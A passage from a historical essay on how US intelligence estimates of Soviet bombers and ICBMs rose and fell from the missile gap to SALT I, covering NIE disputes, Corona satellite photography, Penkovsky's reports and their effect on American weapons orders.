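The review did not produce agreement. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the published text of NIE 11-8-60 from August 1960, the agencies conceded that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale of the Soviet programme. They also gave up estimating the number of missiles from the number of targets, because the results varied too much. They described three possible programmes and recorded who believed in each. The mid-1961 figures below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

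| Programme | Supported by | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Director of Central Intelligence | 150 | 400 |
| B | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| C | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual | | 4 | 91 |

The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's representative placed the Soviets between A and B. Dissenting agencies added 36 footnotes. The uncertainty had been there all along, although Parkinson and Potter complain that the estimate increased it. In February the agencies had kept their range narrow by assuming that the Soviets had either one plant or two, but nothing they knew about Soviet factories justified that limit.

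The Army made the best argument in the document. Its intelligence chief wrote in a footnote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that rejecting these as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He also saw no evidence that the Soviets had built more ICBMs than they needed for testing. Even so, Programme C's projections were more than twice the real figure for 1963 and more than ten times that for 1961.

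Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took such low numbers seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would weaken the case for a large American one. The head of naval intelligence also had a record of doubting Soviet achievements, including the first atomic bomb. It was fair to suspect the Army and Navy of bias, since they had as much to gain from a low number as the Air Force had from a high one. But the suspicion gave the CIA and the Air Force a reason to ignore an argument they could have tested.

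Many people who relied on the estimates did not know they were disputed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, among them the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts, including Wohlstetter, received only the Air Force's figures. To be cautious, they checked whether their conclusions about the danger to American bombers would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies expected 50.

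### What an empty search can prove

Suppose that aircraft have photographed a fifth of the places where a missile base could be, and that the Soviets chose their sites without regard to where the aircraft flew. If there are 20 bases, the chance that all of them lie outside the photographed area is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If there are two, it is 64 per cent. Finding no bases is therefore strong evidence against a large scattered force but weak evidence against a small one. To calculate these chances, an analyst has to know what share of the possible sites the aircraft have photographed and how likely he is to recognise a base in a photograph.

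In 1960 it was unclear how much of the relevant territory the U-2 had photographed and how likely analysts were to spot a base in the photographs. The agencies agreed that the Soviets would need railways to move the SS-6, so they had to search only the land near the tracks, but the U-2 had not covered all of it. A base that consisted of a concrete slab on a siding would also be easy to miss. The Air Force's theory that the missiles were disguised made detection even less likely. If a launch site could look like a monastery, the Air Force could have kept its estimate even after seeing photographs of every mile of railway.

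Only full coverage of all the potential sites could have proved that the Soviets had no missile bases, as Bird concludes, but the agencies did not need to prove that. They had assumed that the Soviets would build up to 100 sites at once, probably widely dispersed. Finding none in a partial search could have been strong evidence against such a force, provided the agencies knew how much the search had covered.

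President Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights he did allow missed most of the areas where the Soviets were likely to deploy missiles. The flights ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 whose planned route would have taken it over launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

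## How Corona photographs and a Soviet colonel lowered the estimate

After losing the U-2, the United States had no overhead photographs of the Soviet Union for 110 days. On 19 August 1960 an American transport aircraft near Hawaii caught a film capsule dropped from a satellite. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The photographs settled most of the argument over the size of the force, but the discovery of a second Soviet missile and the testimony of a Soviet officer had weakened the case for a large one before the best photographs arrived.

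### Film from orbit

Corona began in 1958 as a stopgap. The Air Force was planning a family of reconnaissance satellites, some of which would have transmitted their pictures to the ground, but that programme was late and the press had begun to write about it. According to the programme history released by the CIA (1995), Eisenhower approved a smaller project, which the CIA and the Air Force ran together in secret. Its managers decided to return the film itself to Earth because that seemed the most likely way to get usable pictures soon. As a cover story, the government presented the launches as a scientific series called Discoverer.

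The rockets launched south from the California coast and put the satellite into an orbit that passed near both poles. The Earth turned during each orbit of about an hour and a half, so each pass covered a different strip of ground. The first missions lasted a day and made 17 orbits, seven of them over the Soviet Union and other closed countries. Crews launched in the early afternoon so that those passes would be in daylight. The camera swept from side to side across the flight path, and its mechanism had to compensate for the ground moving past at about five miles a second to keep the pictures from smearing.

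Getting the film back was harder. On its last circuit the satellite tilted 60 degrees downwards and released the capsule. Small rockets spun the capsule to keep it steady, and a larger one slowed it until it dropped out of orbit. It then shed its heat shield and opened a parachute. An aircraft flew over the parachute, snagged it with a trailing hook and winched the capsule aboard. A one-second timing error moved the landing point by five miles. If the aircraft missed, the capsule floated until a ship could reach it. A plug of compressed salt dissolved in the sea water and sank the capsule after a few days, so that nobody else would find it first.

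Between February 1959 and June 1960 the team launched a dozen rockets, eight of them with cameras, and recovered no film. Some satellites never reached orbit. The film tore in the vacuum until Eastman Kodak made it from polyester, and the small rockets that spun the capsule tended to explode until engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas. A test capsule without a camera came back in August 1960, and the first capsule with film followed a week later.

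That flight photographed about 1.5 million square miles of the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, more than all the U-2 flights over Soviet territory combined. *Corona* (Ruffner, 1995), the CIA volume that contains the programme history, reports that interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites on the film. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's. They could not show objects smaller than about 40 feet across, so they could reveal an airfield or a large clearing with roads but little of what stood there. The camera could not see through cloud, and controllers could not delay a satellite already in orbit until a clear day, as they had delayed U-2 flights.

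Successful flights remained rare for another year. The next useful film came back in December 1960 and gave the Americans their first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, though they could not yet be sure what it was. Two more satellites returned film in June and July 1961. Recovery crews pulled the June capsule from the sea, and the July camera failed after exposing three-quarters of its film. By the beginning of August the programme had sent up 17 cameras and recovered usable pictures from four. Those four flights had covered 13 million square miles, nearly half the area the agencies wanted to see.

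### A second missile

On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Parkinson and Potter describe how CIA analysts came to doubt this. An unusual number of aircraft began flying that day to the Tyuratam missile range from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, where the Soviets built missiles, yet no test followed for three months. Agents later reported an explosion at the range that had killed or injured hundreds of people. A new missile had blown up during its first launch attempt. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the missile existed, and the Americans named it the SS-7. A launch in April revealed another new missile, the SS-8.

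The SS-7 weakened the assumption that continued tests of the SS-6 meant wide deployment. The new missile was smaller, could stay fueled, and needed far less ground equipment, so Soviet leaders had good reason to wait for it.

The agencies were slow to draw this conclusion. In June 1961 they noticed that Soviet tests had become much less reliable, and suggested that the Soviets might be trying out redesigned parts or training new crews. They also thought a few of the launches might involve a new missile, but did not expect one in service until about 1963. By September they had sorted the year's 39 launches by type. Thirteen involved the SS-6 or space rockets based on it, and all but one had succeeded. The other 26 involved new vehicles, and about half had failed. But six of the last seven had succeeded, and the agencies now expected the new missile to be ready in the second half of 1962.

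### Penkovsky's report

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and British intelligence in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. A CIA report of 16 May recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted the world to think that he already had an enormous ICBM programme, when it hardly existed. But he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because one party directed the whole economy and had put millions of people to work on them.

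Over the next year or so he supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, nearly all on military subjects. He photographed about half of them at a missile and artillery headquarters or a military academy, and the rest came from the GRU's library. The documents included the secret bulletin of the Soviet missile forces, from which the CIA learned how missile units worked and what they did at each stage of alert. He also gave technical details of the missiles and their warheads.

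Parkinson and Potter judge that the colonel's word alone could not have closed the missile gap, and that it "tentatively supported" an argument most analysts still thought close to heresy. Three weeks after his May 1961 report, the agencies approved an estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. He could have been misinformed or passing on what Soviet intelligence wanted the Americans to believe, and in May nobody had the photographs to check his claims against. He probably had more effect on how analysts saw their own work than on the 1961 numbers. When Inlow read the first report, he recognised that three years of urgent collection had produced very little evidence of Soviet missile production, bases or training.

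### The June estimate

When the agencies approved NIE 11-8-61, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961), on 7 June, they still could not confirm a single launch site outside the test range. They believed that "reasonably good evidence" supported two to four working bases, and named Plesetsk and the abandoned site at Polyarnyy Ural as the best documented. Their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers assumed 10 to 15 bases. They wrote that this assumption rested mainly on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgement of how much they had probably missed.

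They also admitted that they could not tell whether they lacked evidence because their coverage was poor and Soviet secrecy good, or because the Soviets had built little. The dissenters disagreed mostly about which explanation was right.

The Air Force thought Soviet secrecy was hiding launchers. Its intelligence chief counted at least 120 and expected 1,450 by 1966. He listed about 20 more possible bases, and wrote that if some of them proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". On that reasoning, no single failure to find a base could lower his estimate. The State Department thought the probable number was between 75 and 125, and wanted the paper to include a possible maximum as well, which it put at 200. It argued that a president who has to plan for the worst needs to know how bad the worst could be. This was reasonable, but a maximum based on the most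 the Soviets could have built would have revived the old method of estimating capacity.

The Army and Navy correctly estimated "a few" launchers, though they had no better photographs than the other agencies. They pointed out that the SS-6 weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas and depended on railways, so building launchers for it would have been a major undertaking that American intelligence should have noticed. They also observed that in other missile programmes the Soviets had built a trial launch site at the test range before, or at the same time as, the first base in the field. No such ICBM site began to appear at Tyuratam until 1960. The Soviets were therefore unlikely to have had working bases at the start of that year, although the other agencies believed they had.

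### What the test range showed

By 1961 the Americans knew of several launch areas at Tyuratam. Two, called A and B, had massive launchers served directly by rail, as the SS-6 required. The third, Area C, was a simpler pair of pads. Missiles reached it by road, and some of the equipment travelled in vans. Analysts concluded from the site's dimensions and the way crews handled the SS-6 that the Soviets had designed Area C for a smaller missile.

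On that summer's satellite film, interpreters found similar pairs of pads far from the test range. They were certain of three bases, near Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola north-east of Moscow and near Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals, and identified a possible fourth near Kostroma. Yur'ya was the most advanced, but all eight of its launchers were unfinished. They stood in four pairs, with three or four nautical miles between pairs.

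The bases' resemblance to Area C indicated that they were for the new missile, which test flights had shown was not ready. The bases therefore could not add to the Soviet force for some time, even though construction was well under way. The pictures also ruled out the ideas that the Soviets might launch ICBMs from a slab beside a railway siding or hide them in old buildings, two possibilities that had made the search of 1960 so hard to interpret. The real bases covered many square miles, had their own rail spurs and stood near new anti-aircraft missile sites.

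Yur'ya must have been under construction since the autumn of 1959. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down in May 1960 would have photographed it, and Parkinson and Potter believe that analysts could have linked it to Area C and a second missile more than a year earlier than they did.

### From 50–100 launchers to 10–25

In early September the Hyland panel met again to review the new evidence and concluded that the Soviets might have as many as 50 ICBM pads in use or under construction, but no more than 25 in working order. On 21 September the agencies approved a revised estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, whose text appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk, and the high one for a few SS-6 bases that the cameras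 had missed.

| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Projection for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| June: agreed text | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June: State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| June: Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June: Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September: agreed text | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September: Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual | 4 | 91 |

The new estimate was still two and a half to six times too high, but the error was now 6 to 21 launchers, whereas the agencies' February 1960 projection for mid-1961 had been off by well over a hundred. The Air Force had more than halved its own figure in three and a half months, but its intelligence chief still dissented. According to the State Department text, he argued that the Soviets were continuing to test the SS-6, could adapt pads like those at Area C to fire it, and had had more than 18 months to deploy it. The other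 agencies replied that adapting the pads would have meant redesigning much of the equipment that checked, moved, raised and fuelled the missile. The intelligence chief also argued that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a substantial ICBM force. This was his weakest argument, since a leader who was bluffing would behave the same way.

Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, published the gist of the new estimate in the Washington Post. The government made the finding public in October.

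### Why half the ground was enough

The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than 50 per cent of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Almost half of that ground was still unsearched, so in principle it could have held dozens of launchers.

A rough calculation shows why this was unlikely. Interpreters had found one place, Plesetsk, that might have working launchers. If the June estimate was right and the Soviets had ten working bases, each with an even chance of lying in the searched half, the chance that no more than one would lie there is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. For 15 bases it is about one in 2,000. The Air Force's revised figure of 50 launchers would have needed only about six bases of eight launchers each, which raises the chance to 11 per cent. The search was therefore strong evidence against the June figures but only moderate evidence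 against the September dissent.

The calculation assumes that interpreters would recognise a base, which had been doubtful in 1960. By September 1961 there was good evidence that they would, because they had identified about 50 sites for shorter-range missiles, many hidden by woods from people on the ground. The calculation also assumes that the Soviets did not choose their sites to avoid the cameras. They had begun building Yur'ya in 1959, before any satellite had returned a picture.

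Slow construction also helped. A base took about two years to build, so any good picture taken in that time could reveal it, usually long before it was ready to fire.

The photographs also showed how poor the old lists of suspected sites had been. Many places that analysts had suspected for years had no ICBMs, and four remained under suspicion. Two of the five confirmed or possible bases, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, had not been on the lists. Analysts needed more film to make an exact count. According to Ruffner's volume, Corona had photographed 23 of the 25 Soviet ICBM complexes by March 1964 and all of them by June.

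### Missiles aimed at Europe

The new evidence did not lower the agencies' estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles. In June they had estimated that the Soviets would very soon have 250 to 300 of these missiles ready to fire, with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. They based this on sightings of missiles and equipment and on shipments of liquid oxygen, which the missiles burned with their fuel. In September they gave the same number, now for launchers already in service, and said they were more confident in it.

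The satellite film showed a belt of launch sites from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. Interpreters had firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 pads, and the agencies estimated about 75 sites in all. Missiles there could reach NATO targets from Norway to Turkey. About 50 more launchers were probably in the Caucasus, Central Asia and the Far East, within range of targets from Suez to Japan. Interpreters could not tell from the pictures which of the two missiles a site used, or whether it was fully operational, so the count of working launchers still depended partly on judgement.

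The June estimate had the number of missiles right but was wrong about how they were deployed. The agencies had believed that the units were mobile and would drive to launch points in a war. Most of them turned out to use fixed, unprotected sites, which were easier to count and attack. The agencies also concluded that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than previously thought, and now expected 350 to 450 launchers by 1962 or 1963, including those for a new 2,000-mile missile. The autumn of 1961 therefore brought little relief to America's European allies.

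### A forecast based on building sites

The September projection of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963 was also right, since the Soviets had 91. Earlier projections had started from factory output or the number of targets in the United States, but this one started from the bases under construction. For the high figure, the agencies took 25 launchers in service and assumed that the Soviets were building eight bases and would begin four more by the end of the year. At eight launchers per base, that makes 121. For the low figure, they took 10 launchers, six bases under construction and two more to come, which makes 74. They had found three or four of the new bases after searching about half the ground, so it was sensible to assume that six to eight were under construction.

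The method worked because a base that would be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by about the end of 1961. For the same reason, it could not be used to forecast much beyond mid-1963. The agencies declined to give a figure for any later date, though they thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963 if they started enough bases in the coming year. The agencies also still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. They were slightly too relaxed about the near term. They had thought a substantial increase unlikely before the second half of 1962, but the Soviets already had 38 launchers by the middle of that year.

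## Whether better counts led to fewer weapons

By September 1961, American estimates of Soviet bombers and ICBMs had fallen much closer to the true numbers. This affected the arms race only if the government then bought fewer weapons than it had planned. The orders for B-52 bombers, Minuteman missiles and Polaris submarines are the best evidence of whether it did, because officials set targets for each programme both before and after the estimates fell.

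### Targets for the B-52

The first increase came in the early summer of 1955, amid conflicting reports in Washington about Soviet air power. TIME magazine reported that the Secretary of the Air Force, Harold Talbott, had sped up the B-52 schedule by 35 per cent, so that eleven groups with 500 aircraft would be ready in 1958 instead of 1959. At the time, Boeing had built about 30 B-52s and was finishing one a week.

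Early in 1956, shortly before Senator Symington's hearings, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson raised the bomber production target from 17 aircraft a month to 20. In 1957 he cut it to 15 and said that American intelligence had overestimated Soviet production. This is the clearest case in the bomber episode of a new estimate changing an order, because the same official set both targets and gave the estimate as a reason for the cut.

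The saving was smaller than it looked. At 20 aircraft a month Boeing would have built 60 more bombers a year than at 15, but it was delivering only about six a month when Wilson set the higher target, which TIME called "theoretical". Wilson had other reasons for the cut. Boeing was testing an improved B-52, and slower production would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model. A new bomber, the B-58, had done so well in tests that it might compete with the B-52 at lower cost. Wilson also cut the target for the KC-135, the jet tanker that refuelled bombers in the air, from 20 a month to 15, although the Air Force was short of tankers and received only two or three a month. A smaller Soviet bomber fleet would not have reduced the need for American tankers, so he was probably trying to save money as well.

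The administration had resisted extra spending before it had any U-2 photographs. In 1956 Congress voted an additional $900 million for B-52s, and Wilson's critics complained that he had put the money into the Air Force's general budget. Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, says Eisenhower thought the Soviet threat was inflated and cared more about avoiding budget deficits. With those views, he would probably have turned down many requests for bombers even without the U-2.

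This makes it hard to judge the claim by Pedlow and Welzenbach that the photographs allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force extra B-52s. They don't say how many aircraft the Air Force had asked for, and their source is another internal CIA history, about the agency's photographic interpreters. The claim is plausible, since the photographs would have made it much easier for Eisenhower to refuse, but it doesn't show that he would have agreed without them.

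The senators on Symington's subcommittee were not allowed to know about the photographs, so they could not take them into account. The subcommittee published its findings early in 1957, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* reprints them. The senators still believed the Soviet Union was ahead in the rate of technological development and in the speed and quantity of its prototypes, and they blamed American spending limits for holding back modern weapons.

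Boeing kept building B-52s until 1962 and made 744 in all. The 1955 plan for 500 covered only aircraft in combat groups, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the bomber force clearly did not shrink when the Soviet one turned out to be small. The corrected estimate probably slowed the programme and helped keep it from growing larger.

### Minutemen ordered after the gap had closed

The Minuteman was a solid-fuel ICBM that could wait in an underground silo for long periods and launch within minutes. When the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, the United States had 63 ICBMs in place, according to David. All were older types. The first Minutemen entered service late in 1962, more than a year after the lower estimate, so the government could have cut the programme at little cost.

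Instead, the plans grew. Each of the Polaris submarines in the table below carried 16 missiles.

| American plan | Minutemen | Polaris submarines | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's last budget, January 1961 | About 540 | 19 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| Kennedy's revision, March 1961 | 600 | 29 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| Budget of January 1962 | 800 | 41 | 38 (mid-1962) |
| Budget of January 1963 | 950 | 41 | 91 (mid-1963) |
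| Final ceiling, end of 1964 | 1,000 | 41 | About 200 (1964–65) |

John Kennedy had warned of a missile gap in his 1960 election campaign. In February 1961 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he saw no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy sped up construction of Polaris submarines and doubled the country's capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The intelligence agencies were still arguing over Soviet numbers, so he could defend this as a precaution. But the largest increase in the table came in the first budget after the September estimate. Part of that increase was another year's order in a continuing programme, and the table cannot show what Kennedy would have ordered if the estimate had stayed high.

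McNamara said the administration kept to its plan as a hedge because the Soviets had the factories to build a large ICBM force in the near future. The September estimate partly supported him, since it relied on bases already under construction and could not forecast much beyond mid-1963. New American missiles took years to order, build and install, so he had to choose numbers for a later period.

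The columnist Joseph Alsop made the case for such insurance in a comment printed with Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). He recalled that in October 1960 about 70 per cent of the intelligence community doubted there would be a missile gap and 30 per cent still feared one. He argued that doing nothing meant accepting a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. Alsop confused the share of analysts who were worried with the probability that they were right, and he assumed that a Soviet lead would have resulted in an attack. He is more convincing on the general point that a country that could lose everything may reasonably buy weapons against a threat that will probably never appear. A lower estimate may therefore reduce its orders very little.

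In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a history of the Kennedy missile programme, the Australian strategist Desmond Ball argues that the decision to build 1,000 Minutemen came from bargaining between McNamara, the Air Force, the White House and Congress, and that no one had calculated that the country needed that many. By his account, belief in the missile gap had ended before the main decisions of 1961–64, so the administration was not acting on an overestimate of the Soviet force. The Air Force wanted up to 3,000 Minutemen, and the commander of SAC spoke of 10,000. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought several hundred would be enough. McNamara reportedly agreed with them, but said 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress.

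McNamara's hedge explains the January 1962 budget fairly well, but it is less convincing for the additions of 1963 and 1964, when Corona had photographed nearly all the Soviet ICBM complexes and found no large force. Ball's account fits those years better. It also allows that the photographs may have helped, because an official who knew that the Soviets had a few dozen launchers was in a stronger position to refuse 3,000 Minutemen. Nobody can show how large the force would have been without that knowledge.

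President Johnson is often quoted as evidence that satellites saved money. In March 1967 he told a small audience in Nashville, asking them not to quote him, that space photography alone was worth ten times what the whole space programme had cost. He said the United States now knew how many missiles the enemy had, and that its earlier guesses had been far off. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said, but he did not say which things.

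His remark shows that satellites exposed waste, but not that they prevented much of it. It fits the bombers and missiles of the 1950s better than the Minuteman missiles, most of which Kennedy's administration and his own had ordered after Corona's first successes. McNamara made the point more carefully in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech six months later. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about the forces the Soviets planned to build, which the accurate count in 1961 had not shown.

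### Forecasts that were too low

The Soviet force was growing fast when Johnson spoke. In January 1968 the Pentagon reported that the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in service had risen from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, argued that American officials had repeatedly failed to foresee this growth. He took his 51 forecasts from the annual statements in which Secretaries of Defense explained their programmes to Congress. He chose these over the NIEs because the Secretaries gave precise numbers and used them to justify weapons, and because they said their high figures were above the highest in the NIEs. He left out short-term forecasts that covered little more than launchers already under construction.

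| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose high figure exceeded the real number | Average middle forecast, as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

These figures include weapons the Soviets already had when the Secretary made his forecast, which makes the errors look small. Satellites could also detect silos under construction, and Wohlstetter found that officials predicted the completion of those launchers almost exactly, on average 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. The large errors were in forecasts of launchers the Soviets had not yet started. The real increase was three times the middle forecast for ICBMs and about double for submarine missiles. The errors persisted although the means of collecting intelligence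 improved greatly over the decade.

Wohlstetter thought officials were overcorrecting for the missile gap. They also assumed that Soviet leaders shared a common American view that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack. The Soviets had roughly that number in 1964–65, and in April 1965 McNamara said there was no sign they wanted a force as large as the American one. By mid-1967 the Soviets had 570 ICBMs. When Soviet silo construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or because a better missile was nearly ready, unnamed officials told the press that the programme was levelling off.

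Low forecasts of Soviet forces probably did more than the satellite counts to hold the Minuteman force at 1,000. McNamara settled on that number when he expected the Soviets to remain far behind. Had he known they would have 1,618 launchers by 1972, he would have found it much harder to stop there. A perfect forecast of Soviet plans might therefore have led the United States to build more missiles, which undermines his 1967 remark that better information about those plans would have meant a smaller American arsenal.

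Wohlstetter argued that high or low estimates have no fixed effect on weapons orders. McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence of American cities because he expected Soviet offensive forces to be large enough to overwhelm it. In the early 1950s, however, the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers after influential studies assumed that it would face no ICBMs until the late 1960s. American spending on strategic weapons fell by almost two-thirds from the late 1950s. Wohlstetter attributed this mainly to the limits of nuclear weapons as a substitute for ordinary forces, the limits of strategic defence, and better ways to protect missiles and bombers, and did not mention better intelligence.

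Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, an arms control advocate, replied that Wohlstetter had been selective in what he counted. They agreed that the United States had underestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, but said it had overestimated their accuracy and how soon they would carry multiple warheads. In 1970 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird warned that the Soviet SS-9 could have separately aimed warheads by mid-1971. Officials used such warnings to justify Safeguard, a system to defend American missile silos. David reports that by the end of 1973 only about a third of the SS-9s carried more than one warhead, and that each of those missiles could hit only targets close to one another.

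Halperin and Stone also argued that the threat described to Congress could differ from the secret estimate, because officials could make a small threat look large by disclosing only some of the classified figures. The bomber gap had shown that this was possible, since the Senate had heard the Air Force's figures without the evidence against them.

The argument was still going on in 2019, when the Arms Control Association published two letters about it in *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate*. Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter for over 20 years, defended the numbers and noted that Wohlstetter had favoured cuts to equal, lower totals. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had been one of Wohlstetter's opponents, accused him of cherry-picking and of ignoring the American lead in missile warheads. On the evidence, both the underestimate of numbers and the overestimate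 of quality were real. Satellites can photograph silos but cannot show how accurate the missiles inside are.

### The system at Tallinn

The clearest case of a photographed weapon causing alarm involved a Soviet defence system that the Americans named after Tallinn, in Estonia, where they had seen an early site. American agencies argued at length over whether its missile, the SA-5, could shoot down incoming warheads as well as aircraft. Photographs could show launchers and radars but could not settle how well the missile would perform against a small warhead falling from space at several miles a second.

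American analysts had reasons for suspicion. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled in his comment on Wohlstetter's work that the Soviets had designed an earlier missile, the Griffon, for use against both aircraft and warheads, tested it in both roles, and shown films of the tests on television. According to Nitze, American analysts at one point expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones that analysts could identify as missile defences.

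The photographs were much more useful at Moscow. A Gambit satellite photographed a prototype launch site for anti-missile interceptors at the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan, and the prototype was identical to eight sites under construction around the capital. By comparing them, as they had done to identify the ICBM bases of 1961, analysts knew that Moscow would have a missile defence. They did not know whether the system at Tallinn would extend it to the rest of the country.

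Multiple warheads were an obvious answer to such a defence. If a defender has 100 interceptors and each can destroy one warhead, 100 single-warhead missiles may achieve nothing. If each missile carries three warheads, at least 200 of the 300 get through, and the attacker needs no new silos. Nitze wrote that the United States decided to put many warheads on its new Poseidon submarine missile and several on the Minuteman III partly because it expected Soviet defences.

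In his 1967 statement to Congress, McNamara acknowledged uncertainty about both the Moscow and Tallinn systems, but he wanted to plan on the assumption that the Soviets would have some missile defence around their major cities by the early 1970s. He repeated this in 1968. Halperin and Stone say that this assumption was at least the official reason he approved multiple warheads. Within a year, they add, almost all intelligence analysts agreed that the Tallinn system could not stop missiles. The Soviets never built the Moscow system around any other city.

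Analysts corrected their mistake about the Tallinn system before the United States began deploying the Minuteman III in 1970, but the deployment went ahead. By then the missile no longer depended on that argument. Multiple warheads also let the Air Force cover more targets without going above 1,000 Minutemen, and American designers had begun work on the idea in the early 1960s. A government with several reasons to build a weapon can lose one and still build it. The Tallinn system probably made approval easier, but it did not create the programme.

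Nitze drew a more favourable lesson. He believed that the Soviets had given up the SA-5's anti-missile role because it would not work against the new American warheads. If he was right, the misreading discouraged a Soviet missile defence, but he cited no Soviet evidence. Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, saw the same events as pointless imitation in his 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson, in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), summarises his view that the United States had answered Soviet moves towards missile defence with missile defences and multiple warheads of its own, and that Moscow then took similar steps.

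### What SALT I could count

Satellites affected the arms race most directly through the agreements that Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. The main ones are usually called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers for five years and barred both sides from starting to build new ones after 1 July 1972. According to David, it limited the United States to 710 submarine launchers on 44 boats and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. Each side could reach its full total only by retiring older ICBM launchers.

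The negotiators limited launchers because each side could count the other's without permission to visit. A silo takes many months to build and cannot move, and satellites could photograph a submarine in the shipyard. Missiles in a warehouse and warheads under a nose cone were much harder to see. The agreement relied on "national technical means" of verification, which both governments understood to include satellite photographs and intercepted signals. It also forbade deliberate concealment that would impede these methods. In accepting the limit, the American government relied on its ability to find every Soviet base, though it had once struggled to identify a single one.

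The agreement limited Soviet ICBM numbers more than American ones. The Soviets had added hundreds of launchers since late 1968, while the Americans were building no new silos. The freeze ended growth that American officials had failed to predict for most of a decade. It may have stopped less than it appears, because the Soviets had begun testing a new generation of missiles in early 1972 and might have slowed silo construction anyway.

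The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed at the same time, did more. It allowed each side 100 launchers for anti-missile interceptors at each of two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. This limited the Soviet force to a tiny fraction of the 8,000 to 10,000 interceptors that American analysts had once expected. The United States operated its own system only briefly, in 1975 and 1976. Satellites checked compliance, and the CIA reported to the president on Soviet construction and testing that might violate the treaty.

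Satellites made these limits possible, but the two governments wanted them for other reasons. Nixon sought better relations with Moscow and an agreement before the 1972 election. McNamara had already argued that offensive missiles could overwhelm a missile defence, and multiple warheads strengthened that argument. According to the historian James Cameron, the 1972 agreements fitted the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that the purpose of arms control was stability between the superpowers. Both leaders could accept limits with some confidence because they expected to detect a large violation before it became dangerous. On this evidence, the case that intelligence dampened the arms race is stronger for SALT I than for the end of either gap.

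The Interim Agreement did not cover long-range bombers, cruise missiles or the number of warheads on a missile. It let both sides make their missiles more accurate, and it let the Soviets put new missiles into old silos. Soviet engineers were already testing replacements for the SS-9 and the SS-11, and the SS-11's replacement fitted its modified silos and could carry several warheads. Satellite photographs would show the same number of launchers after the new missiles were installed.

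Warnke reports that the Senate approved SALT I in return for an extensive programme of new American weapons. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, called for more accurate missiles and larger warheads. The Congressional Record lists other weapons programmes he wanted to start or continue, including a larger ICBM for the Minuteman silos, a mobile ICBM, the Trident submarine and its missile, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber.

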